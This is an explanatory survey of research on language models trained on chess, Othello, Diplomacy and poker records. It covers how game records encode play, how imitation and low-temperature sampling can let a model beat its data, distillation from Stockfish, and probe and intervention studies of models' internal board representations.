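# Chess and Diplomacy as precedents for language models in strategic games

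## Three games and their written records

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. A written record of a game is also a text, so researchers have trained language models on such records to find out whether a program that only predicts text can learn to play. Much of the evidence comes from chess. There was a different kind of success in the board game Diplomacy in 2022, when Meta's system Cicero negotiated and played with people at a human level. Researchers who build language models for poker now cite both games as precedents. How well those precedents apply to poker depends on the rules of the three games and on how much of each game its written record includes.

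### The rules

In chess, two players take turns moving pieces on a board they can both see in full. Under *Article 1* of the laws of FIDE, the world chess federation, the aim is checkmate, an attack on the opponent's king that leaves the opponent no legal move.

Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding a European power at the start of the twentieth century. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. The number of centres a power owns limits how many armies and fleets it can keep. A player who takes 18 centres wins, though many games end in an agreed draw. The game has no dice or cards, so the same orders from the same position always produce the same result.

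Each turn begins with negotiation, when any two players can exchange private messages in whatever words they like, and promises are not binding. Then every player secretly writes one order for each unit, and all the orders take effect together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit; a fleet can also carry an army across water. All units have the same strength, so an army needs support to dislodge another. An army moving from Paris to Burgundy defeats a single defender if an army in Marseille supports the move, two against one. If a third army attacks Marseille in the same turn, the support fails and so does the attack on Burgundy. Units may support another power's units, and much of the bargaining is about this support, which a player can promise and then not order.

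Texas hold'em is the most popular form of poker. Two players start the pot with forced bets, the small blind and the larger big blind. Each player receives two private cards, called hole cards. Five shared cards then appear face up in three stages: three at once (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). One round of betting comes before the flop and one after each stage. A player who faces no bet can bet or check, which costs nothing. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, raise it, or fold and give up any claim to the pot. Players who remain after the last round show their cards, and the best five-card combination wins. If everyone else folds, the last player takes the pot without showing any cards. A hand is one such deal, from blinds to pot.

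### What a record keeps

Here is the start of a chess game:

```
e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1b5
```

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) uses this example. Each item names the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so the last one moves White's bishop from f1 to b5. Anyone who knows the starting position can replay the list and work out where every piece stands. The more familiar notation, in which the same game begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, carries the same information. The list omits the reasons for a move, the alternatives a player considered and, unless someone has added ratings, the players' skill.

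A Diplomacy record looks like this, in the notation of Paquette and colleagues:

```
A PAR - BUR
A MAR S A PAR - BUR
```

In a turn of Diplomacy, the army in Paris might move to Burgundy with support from the army in Marseille. Given the orders of all seven powers, a program can work out the next map exactly, but not the intentions behind the orders. If both armies are French, one player is coordinating two units. If the army in Marseille is Italian, its support is one side of a bargain, and the orders don't show what France offered in return or whether Italy plans to attack France next season. Paquette and colleagues collected 156,468 games, 105,266 of them from the version with private messages, but their collection holds only the orders. The messages would help, but they wouldn't settle what the players intended. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper by Bakhtin, Brown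 and colleagues that introduced Cicero, points out that a player's eventual orders may not match a message, either because the sender lied or because later talk changed the plan.

Poker records, called hand histories, lose something more basic. These lines come from PHH's *Motivational Examples*, part of the documentation of the Poker Hand History format:

```
d dh p1 Ac2d
d dh p2 ????
d dh p3 7h6h
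```

The dealer ("d") deals hole cards ("dh") to three players. Phil Ivey receives the ace of clubs and the two of diamonds, and Tom Dwan the seven and six of hearts. Patrik Antonius, the second player, receives two cards, which the record shows only as question marks and never reveals later. According to Guinness World Records' *Largest pot won in a televised poker game*, Antonius folded, and Dwan's straight from three to seven then beat Ivey's from ace to five for a pot of $1.1 million.

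Such gaps are common in poker records. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (Kim, 2023), which introduced the format, prints a hand from the 2019 World Series of Poker in which two of the four players fold early and their cards remain unknown. For *PokerGPT*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) started from the logs of the gambling site PokerStars, which list the blinds, seats, chips, bets and shared cards, along with any private cards that players showed at the end. They kept only hands that reached this showdown, so the cards are known, but the sample is skewed because it leaves out bluffs that made everyone else fold. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) found no large and complete set of hands, so they simulated their own for *Emergent World Beliefs*. Their records have no gaps, but simple programmed players made all the decisions.

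### How predicting text becomes playing

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that did come next receives a higher probability. Toshniwal and colleagues made each square of the chessboard a token. Adding a few symbols for pieces and for the start and end of a game gave a vocabulary of 77 tokens.

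Suppose the model has received the first six moves of the game above, and call this history *h*. Its probability for the bishop move is then

P(f1b5 | *h*) = P(f1 | *h*) × P(b5 | *h*, f1),

the probability that the next token is f1, times the probability that b5 follows it. The same calculation gives a probability for every other move. A rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is a policy, so a model of chess records already contains a policy for chess. To play a game, a program supplies the moves so far, selects a move from the model's probabilities, adds the opponent's reply to the text and repeats. It can always take the likeliest move or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The difference matters little in most chess positions and a good deal in poker, where a predictable player is easy to beat.

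Good prediction requires some grasp of the position. After the token f1, the bishop can legally move only to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A model that favours g1 has apparently misidentified the piece, since bishops move diagonally, and one that favours g2 has failed to account for the pawn there. Training does not enforce the rules, however. An illegal move is just a poor prediction, and experimenters must either count it as an error or block it. Paquette and colleagues blocked impossible orders by setting their probability to zero.

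Hidden cards change what the model has to predict from. Kamel and colleagues express the difference in one equation, where *z* stands for the part of the situation that the text does not show:

P(next token | *h*) = Σ P(next token | *z*, *h*) × P(*z* | *h*),

with the sum running over all possible values of *z*. In chess the moves fix the board, so a single *z* has probability 1 and the sum disappears. In poker the sum runs over the cards the players might hold. Imagine an opponent who folds nine times in ten with weak cards and never with strong ones. If the betting so far makes weak cards 40 per cent likely, the best forecast of a fold is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent. To forecast well, a model therefore needs something equivalent to a probability for each possible holding, which poker players call a range.

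A hand history with every card filled in creates the opposite problem, because a model given all the cards can learn to act on knowledge that no player at the table would have. For the model to imitate a player properly, the training text must include that player's cards and mask the rest, as Huang and colleagues did by writing opponents' cards as asterisks.

### Terms for training and for strength

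*Imitation*, which some papers call behavioural cloning, means training a model to predict the action that a player took in a recorded situation. For each example, the training program computes a penalty of −log P(action | situation), which is zero if the model gave the recorded action a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. The penalty does not depend on whether the action was good. The recorded player can also be a program. In one experiment in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate the choices of Stockfish, a leading chess program.

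Some models start with random parameters and train only on game records. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model this way on chess games, one character at a time and without giving it the rules. *Fine-tuning* takes a model already trained on other data, usually general text, and trains it further on data for one task. PokerGPT is a fine-tuned model. A *general-purpose model* is built for broad use, such as the models behind chatbots, and researchers ask it to play with no special training for the game.

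*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on rewards for its own actions instead of on recorded actions, and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In their Diplomacy experiments, Paquette and colleagues gave the model a point for each supply centre gained, took one away for each centre lost, and added a larger reward at the end of the game. When the opponents are copies of the same model, the method is called *self-play*. Bakhtin and colleagues note that in finite games between two players with strictly opposed interests, certain self-play methods converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee does not hold when players can gain by cooperating, because copies of one model may settle on conventions that people do not share.

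*Search* means examining possible continuations during play and comparing where they lead before choosing an action. Unlike Stockfish, a language model that plays its most likely next move does not search, although it may have learned from players or programs that did.

Chess is a game of *perfect information*, since both players see the whole state. Poker is a game of *imperfect information*, since players can't see each other's cards, and a folded hand may never be revealed. Diplomacy falls between them. Game theorists would class its simultaneous orders as a form of imperfect information, because each player chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. But this hides only the other players' decisions, and only until the orders are revealed that turn, when everyone sees the same map.

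Chess researchers usually report strength as an *Elo rating*, a number computed from results. For players rated A and B, the standard formula predicts that the first will score

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points thus predicts about 76 per cent of the points. The number has meaning only within the group of players whose results produced it. On the chess site Lichess, the largest model of Ruoss and colleagues earned a rating of 2299 against other programs and 2895 against people.

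Poker researchers count winnings in big blinds per hundred hands, written *bb/100*. With a $2 big blind, 5 bb/100 means an average profit of $10 every hundred hands. Many papers instead use thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), and 5 bb/100 equals 50 mbb/hand. Luck makes the figure noisy. After 10,000 hands against a single opponent, Huang and colleagues still reported a spread of 49 mbb/hand either way, about 5 bb/100. A win rate also depends on the opposition, so a large one may reflect a weak opponent.

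### Why poker researchers look back

Poker papers cite these precedents. *POKERBENCH* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on poker decisions, cites the chess model of Ruoss and colleagues as an attempt at grandmaster-level play without search, then turns to attempts at poker. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), which describes a system that gives general-purpose models expert poker advice, cites Cicero for combining a language model with strategic planning. Kamel and colleagues go further and apply to poker the methods that earlier researchers used to look for a representation of the board inside models of chess and Othello.

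A citation of this kind shows where an idea came from, but not whether the earlier result carries over to poker. Zhuang and colleagues note that chess players can see every piece, while poker players cannot see each other's cards. The chess model they cite also had the advantage of learning from positions that Stockfish had evaluated by search, which provide far more information than a list of moves. How useful the older work is to a poker researcher depends on the answers to five questions.

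1. Can a model learn the rules and the state of a game from records alone? Chess offers a clean test, because the moves determine the board and an experimenter can check every prediction against it.
2. Does imitation stop at the level of its data? A faithful copy of average players should play like an average player, unless predicting many people at once cancels out their individual mistakes.
3. What do search and reinforcement learning add to a policy that began as a copy?
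4. Must language be tied to a plan? A model can write a persuasive offer of support in Diplomacy without any connection to the orders that will follow.
5. Which of the answers survive hidden cards, when the record no longer fixes the situation and an opponent can profit from a predictable policy?

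## Training experiments on chess game records

In the early chess experiments, researchers counted legal moves before they measured playing strength, because that test works even for a model too weak to win a game. They later rated the models' play and asked whether a model could beat the players whose games it was trained on.

### From legal moves to whole games

Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020), in *The Chess Transformer*, fine-tuned GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web text, to produce chess games in standard notation. Most of the training games came from players rated above 2,000. The model's games often began with recognised openings, but about one move in ten was illegal. In one printed example, both sides follow a standard line of the Sicilian Defence for eight moves. White then captures a pawn on e6 with a rook, although neither white rook can reach that square. A bishop or a knight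 could have made the capture.

Noever and colleagues did not rate the model's play. The number 2,637 in their paper describes the text of game records, though it can be mistaken for the model's rating. Some of the training games listed the players' ratings in a header, and the model wrote similar headers above the games it generated.

A year later, Toshniwal and colleagues tested more directly whether models could predict legal moves, using transformers that learned from move lists alone. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, can draw on every earlier token when predicting the next one. Given enough games, these models tracked the pieces and predicted legal moves with high accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers replaced full access to the earlier moves with an approximation. That makes sense in chess, where a rook that last moved thirty turns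 ago still controls its file. When there were few training games, showing the model the state of the board during training also helped.

DeLeo and Guven (2022), in *Learning Chess with Language Models and Transformers*, gave their model the current position at every move. They trained BERT, a language model that fills in masked words, on written descriptions of positions, each paired with a move. The moves came from games that Stockfish played against itself, and they kept only the first three moves by each side. The model therefore saw no middlegames in training, but 35 moves into a game 75 per cent of its moves were still valid. It won no games against Stockfish at full strength. It lasted 32 moves on average, but that figure overstates how well it played, because they substituted a Stockfish move whenever the model produced an invalid one.

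For *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an existing language model on game records and writing about chess, including some 8,000 books, 140,000 forum posts and 245,000 annotated games. In one test, the model received a list of moves and the square of the piece to move next, and had to name a square that piece could legally reach. It scored 93 to 99.5 per cent, depending on the length and type of game, compared with 23 to 52 per cent before fine-tuning. The model did worse at finding checkmate in one move, succeeding in 71 per cent of positions with a hint in the prompt that a mate was available and in 27 per cent without it.

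Feng and colleagues also tested whether stating a higher player rating in the prompt made the model play better. They scored each move the model chose by how often it had led to wins in recorded games; random moves score about 50. The model scored 59.4 when the stated rating was 700 to 1000 and 59.8 when it was 2700 to 3000, a difference well within the margin of error. Although the training data included games by professionals and by chess programs, the model seems to have learned one average policy for players of all ratings.

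Those tests used single positions, whereas Karvonen had his models play whole games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, which he puts at a rating of about 1300. The larger of his two models scored 64 per cent of the points and the smaller 46 per cent, which correspond to ratings near 1400 and 1270 under the standard Elo formula. He stopped unfinished games after 90 turns and used Stockfish's evaluation to decide the result. The larger model took 38 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards.

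This experiment is good evidence that game records are enough to teach a model to play chess. The models were trained only on moves, so they could not have learned chess from books or web pages, as a fine-tuned model might have. They also were not reciting whole games. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 of their games, and by the tenth turn none matched any of the 16 million games in the training data.

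Training experiments of this kind can't show why a model chose a particular move. If it recaptures a knight, it may have represented the board and compared the alternatives, or it may have learned that a capture on a square is usually followed by another capture there. Either process would produce the same text. A researcher has to look inside the model to tell them apart, as Karvonen later did with probes.

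In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) studied how many examples a language model needs to learn the rules of chess. The idea came from a novella by Stefan Zweig in which a prisoner masters chess from a book of 150 games. Fauber fine-tuned two small language models on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples, each listing the pieces on the board and one move by White. Most of the games came from books about the masters of Zweig's time. Before fine-tuning, neither model produced a legal move in this format, nor did eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters.

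After a million examples, the larger model's moves were almost always legal in ordinary test positions. On a separate set of problems that called for check or checkmate, only about 60 per cent were legal and 12 per cent solved the problem. The second test is probably the better guide, because a random split must have put many of the same positions into both training and testing. Fauber's collection held 10 million pairs of position and move, but only about 80,000 were distinct. Fauber estimated that Zweig's prisoner had about 6,000 white moves to learn from.

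The table sets the six experiments side by side. Their tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Experiment | Model | Data and training target | Legal moves | Strength in full games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noever and colleagues | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 2.8 million games; next token | About 90% | Not rated |
| Toshniwal and colleagues | Transformer | Move lists only; next token | High, given enough games | Not rated |
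| DeLeo and Guven | BERT | Openings of 30,000 Stockfish games; masked text, including the move | 75% at move 35 | No wins |
| Feng and colleagues | 2.8 billion parameters | 17.5 million Lichess games, other games and chess writing; next token | 93–99.5% (destination square only) | Main tests used single positions |
| Karvonen | 25 and 50 million parameters | 16 million Lichess games; next character | 99.6% and 99.8% | About 1270 and 1400 |
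| Fauber | 28 and 125 million parameters | Up to 1 million positions; White's move | Larger model: nearly 100% in ordinary positions, about 60% in problems | Not rated |

### How a copy can beat the players it copies

None of these models played better than the people in its data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model could. They start from what perfect imitation would produce. Suppose *k* players contributed equally to the records, and player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x* with probability fᵢ(*y* | *x*). A model that fits the records perfectly learns the average of their policies:

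f(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ fᵢ(*y* | *x*)

If the model draws its moves from this average, its expected result is the average of the players' results. At least one player must do as well as the average, so the model can't beat them all.

The way out is to change how the program selects moves after training. A setting called *temperature*, written τ, sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before a move is drawn. In its usual form it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

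P_τ(*y*) = P(*y*)^(1/τ) / Σ P(*y*′)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. As the temperature approaches zero, the likeliest move takes all the probability.

Suppose that in some position players find the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make one of ten mistakes, each with a probability of 6 per cent. A model that has learned these frequencies also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time when it samples at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.16 for the best move and 0.0036 for each mistake, so the best move's share of the total rises to 82 per cent. Near temperature zero, the model almost always plays the best move. Lowering the temperature therefore works like a vote among the recorded moves, which the best move wins without a majority because the mistakes split the remaining votes.

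Voting does not help when many players make the same mistake. If half the players choose the same bad move and 40 per cent choose the right one, the model at low temperature plays the bad move every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat every player in its data at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always choosing the most likely move would beat the best of those players. They give two cases where this holds. In the first, the data come from a single player who chooses the best move most of the time and a random move otherwise, so a model that always chooses the most likely move is stronger than that player. In the second, each player is perfect in one kind of position and plays at random elsewhere. The random moves are spread evenly over the alternatives, so the specialist's choice makes the best move the most likely one in each position.

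These proofs assume that every player has faced every position. In real games, most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the records, so the model sees only one player's choice of move in each. For the effect to last through a game, the model must generalize from similar positions.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023, excluding games above a rating limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained moves and results but no ratings. Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and forfeited a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. The researchers had first rated those Stockfish levels on Lichess, against programs that imitate human players of known strength.

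At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The first was therefore rated nearly 500 points above the best players in its data, and the second about 200 points above. This advantage disappeared at higher temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500 at any temperature.

The gain came from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games by the model with the lowest limit and used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after the move it played and after moves it would have sampled at temperature 1. Low temperature raised the average from 37.8 to just under 40 per cent, but in some positions the improvement exceeded 5 percentage points. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonable moves for most of the game and then making one serious blunder,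 which the vote removes if each player blunders differently.

Fauber found that his model improved at higher temperatures, which seems to contradict this. At a temperature of 3.5, it solved 24 per cent of the check and mate problems, twice as many as before. But he gave the model up to 100 tries to produce a legal move, so randomness helped it get away from an illegal first choice.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to pass 1500 because its data lacked diversity. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes scattered errors, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose, as their explanation predicts. However, this measure leaves out most of the middlegame, because those positions are too rare to compare.

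The size of the models is another possible reason. Karvonen's larger model also had 50 million parameters and was trained on the same notation. Its training games had an average rating of 1690, well above the limits in *Transcendence*, yet it reached only about 1400. The two ratings come from different scales, so the comparison is rough, but a network of this size may level off near 1500 whatever games it is trained on. Three models are too few to rule that out.

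Later work shows that training a model on strong players' games does not necessarily make it play as well as they do. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a model that reached a rating of 1837 by learning to predict moves, without search or rewards. Its developers trained a version of it further on the games of individual players, including the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Wesley So. This improved its predictions for 13 of the 14 players, by up to 3.2 percentage points, but its rating stayed within 40 points of its starting level of around 1890. Grandmasters' moves often depend on calculation that the game record leaves out, which may be why predicting a few more of them did not make the model play at their level.

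A model trained to imitate chess players can therefore play better than they do. Zhang and colleagues state that this gain comes from sampling at low temperature, which removes errors, and that it is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond those of human experts. Their method also works only if being predictable is a small disadvantage, which is true in chess but not in poker.

### A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

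The chess model that poker researchers cite for its strength learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of the players' moves. Ruoss and colleagues took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. In each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, about 29 per position, which would take nearly 8,900 days to compute one after another.

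The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates from a position and a move. To play, a program asks it about every legal move and takes the one with the highest predicted chance of winning:

chosen move = the legal move *a* with the highest Q(*s*, *a*),

where Q(*s*, *a*) is the model's prediction for move *a* in position *s*.

Training a model to reproduce another system's output, here Stockfish's evaluations, is called *distillation*. The human players determined only which positions appeared in the data. When a player gave away a queen, the model learned Stockfish's evaluations of that move and its alternatives, whereas a model trained on game records would have learned to predict the blunder. The training data included no chess commentary, and each input was a single position without the moves that led to it. The model's strength is therefore weak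 evidence about how much strategy a language model can learn from human text. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also distinguishes transformers trained on Stockfish's annotations from those trained only on move histories.

The transformer reached much of Stockfish's playing strength, but not all of it. Against other programs on Lichess, it earned a rating of 2299, while Stockfish earned 2713 with 50 milliseconds per move, the same time it had used to produce the training data.

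Ruoss and colleagues also tested how much the estimates mattered, using a smaller model of 9 million parameters. It solved 83 per cent of a set of chess puzzles when trained on the full set of estimates, but 66 per cent when trained only to copy Stockfish's preferred move. Most of this gap seems to come from the amount of data, since each position supplies one preferred move but an estimate for every legal move. The gap largely disappeared when the models were trained on equal numbers of examples.

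*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* first appeared in February 2024 as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The model plays without examining continuations, but search produced every number it learned from. Fauber wrote the same year that the work relied heavily on Stockfish's search. Developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, accepted the phrase "without search" in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) but described the project as distilling a search-based algorithm. The later title is more exact, because amortising planning means doing the demanding calculation in advance, during training, and reusing the result in play. The revised abstract also uses the narrower phrase "no explicit search".

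Ruoss and colleagues made a small exception even during play, consulting Stockfish in completely won positions. The model may rate several moves in such a position at almost 100 per cent, and since it has no memory of its earlier moves, it can keep switching between winning plans without ever giving checkmate. If the model rated all of its top five moves above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. This help came only after the model had reached a winning position, but it could still turn a draw into a win.

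The description of the model as a "grandmaster" is also disputed. It rests on the model's rating of 2895 against people, almost 600 points higher than its rating against programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions that a program would play on, people and programs seldom play each other and so their ratings may not be on the same scale, and programs may punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They claim grandmaster strength only against people. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which builds on a stronger chess network, cites the same two ratings and avoids the word for its own model because it "outruns the evidence". *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) still credits the transformer with grandmaster-level chess without search, which it says the model achieved by learning a value function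 that estimates the chances of winning.

Ruoss and colleagues expected a model trained this way to stay close to its teacher's level at best. Since then, *Chessformer* (2026) has reported a network that learned from games generated in an earlier run of Leela Chess Zero and became stronger than the network that generated them. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation*, networks of this family learn to match the moves that a search preferred. The new network could therefore surpass the old one because it was copying the old network together with its search.

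Language models have gained from search in a similar way. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) note that fine-tuning language models on chess had made them only modestly strong players. The researchers connected a language model to one of Leela's networks and repeatedly trained it on the results of its own searches, which raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

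## Experiments on what chess models represent internally

A model that plays legal moves might be keeping track of the pieces or relying on patterns in the text. Researchers have tested this by reading the position from the model's activations, then changing those activations to see whether its moves change too.

### Probes and interventions

A transformer processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token, and the next layer updates the list. In Karvonen's chess models each list contains 512 numbers. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the game from one of these lists.

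To build a probe, a researcher runs recorded games through the finished model and saves its activations. An ordinary chess program replays the same games and supplies the correct answer for each square, which is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours. The probe learns to choose among these 13 possibilities, while the model itself stays unchanged. For a single square, Karvonen used the formula

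P(contents of the square) = softmax(*A* · *W*),

where *A* is the list of 512 activations and *W* is a 512 × 13 table of weights learned in training. The softmax function turns the 13 resulting scores into probabilities. He trained his probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which the model had seen.

High accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model represents the board. Many squares are empty, so a probe can score well by guessing "empty", and even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves it receives. Researchers therefore train a second probe on a copy of the model with random weights and compare the scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a complicated probe may itself be computing the board position. A *linear* probe, like the one above, can only add up weighted activations, so most of the computation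 must have happened inside the model.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers need an *intervention* to show that. They leave the move list alone but change the activations until the probe's output matches a different board, such as one with a pawn missing. If the model then predicts moves that are legal on the altered board, the representation affects its choice of move.

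### The first experiments, on Othello

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced this combination of methods with Othello, a game in which placing a disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line. They trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its first-choice prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when they removed every training game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings.

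Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer of computation misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent, against about 26 per cent for the random network. The researchers then altered one square of the model's internal board in each of 2,000 test positions and compared its predictions with the moves that were legal after the change. Half of the altered boards could never arise in legal play. On those boards, the model made 0.06 errors per position with the intervention and 2.59 without it. On boards that could arise, it made 0.12 with the intervention and 2.68 without it.

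The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labelled the discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe read 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, up from about 75 per cent. Adding a vector to the activations also changed the internal board as effectively as the more elaborate earlier method. These results largely answer the objection that the probe was computing the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the layout of the board.

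### The board inside a chess model

Nanda and colleagues had poor results with a model trained on human Othello games, which suggested that a model might form a clear internal representation of the board only when trained on random games. Karvonen suspected that the problem was too few human games, and for chess he could get about 120 times as many.

His best probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in the larger model and 99.1 per cent in the smaller one, compared with about 75 per cent for models with random weights. On a 64-square board, 99.6 per cent accuracy means roughly one misread square in every four positions. Probes read the board most accurately at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model and layer 12 of 16 in the larger, so both models took most of their layers to compute it.

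Karvonen tested the intervention on 5,000 positions. In each, he found the piece the model was about to move, erased it from the model's internal board by subtracting the probe's vector for it, and sampled five new moves. In the larger model, 92 per cent of these moves were legal on the altered board. Without the intervention, only 41 per cent were, mostly because the model kept moving the piece that was missing from the altered board.

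Some of that improvement could come merely from discouraging the model from moving one piece. Stronger evidence is that only 85.4 per cent of the new moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6 per cent of them must have been legal only on the altered one, such as a queen moving to the square the erased pawn had occupied. The edit was also imprecise, because erasing one pawn made the other pawns less distinct in the internal board.

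### An estimate of the players' skill

The move lists did not include ratings, but a model that predicts human moves can benefit from estimating how strong the players are. Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3 per cent on a model with random weights. When he used a probe to predict the exact rating, it was off by 150 points on average, not far from the random baseline's 215. Most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor estimate could be fairly close.

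To test whether this estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and from 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players'. He added this "skill vector" to the model's activations during play, or subtracted it, and had the model play 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish in each condition. The table gives the percentage of points the models scored.

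| Model and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| Larger model, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| Smaller model, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

From the normal starting position, adding the vector helped only slightly. The model was weaker than the average player in its training games, so it was probably already predicting the moves of players better than itself. After 20 random moves, the same vector multiplied the larger model's score by 2.6. Karvonen suggests that random moves resemble weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. His skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of such games as low-skilled, which supports this explanation.

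A model trained by imitation can therefore play below its ability because of the text it is continuing. ChessGPT hardly changed its play when a prompt stated a higher rating, but Karvonen's models adjusted theirs to the skill shown in the moves themselves.

### Features found without labels

A probe can find only what a researcher asks it to look for. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used a method that needs no list of chess concepts in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* learns to rebuild each list of activations *x* from a few entries in a large dictionary:

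*x* ≈ *b* + Σ fᵢ(*x*) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(*x*) is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time. The term *b* is a constant. The dictionaries here had 4,096 or 8,192 features for activations of 512 numbers.

The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders each for Karvonen's eight-layer chess model and Othello-GPT. They did not check what the features detected until training was finished. Many responded to superficial properties of the text, such as a particular character. Others detected a knight on f3, or a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

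To measure how much of the board the features captured, the researchers kept those that indicated a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95 per cent precision, and used them to reconstruct positions from new games. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrongly added pieces, the best chess autoencoder scored 0.85 and the best Othello one 0.95. With random weights the scores were 0.01 and 0.08. Since the autoencoders were trained without board positions, this is good evidence that the probes had not imposed the board on the activations. Linear probes still scored higher, at 0.98 and 0.99, so the autoencoders missed some of the information.

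### Look-ahead in the Leela network

The best evidence that a chess network considers future positions, as well as representing the current one, comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine and not a language model. Its network receives the board directly and does not have to reconstruct it from text. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network without its usual search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

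The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on the first move, Black captures it on the second, and White gives checkmate with a rook on the third. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

The researchers made a small change to each position, ran the network on the changed version, and copied one square's activations from that run into the run on the original position. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would cut a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Almost all other squares had a much smaller effect. A probe also predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

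The evidence covers one line of play in difficult tactical positions, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search program does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so a network may represent a good continuation and still choose another move. The look-ahead result also does not transfer easily to models trained on game records, because this version of Leela learned from the results of searches by an earlier network, whereas Karvonen's models learned only from the moves people played.

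### Where the internal board fails

Legal moves and accurate probes can both make a model's internal representation of a game look better than it is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with legal moves using a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because the columns are almost never full.

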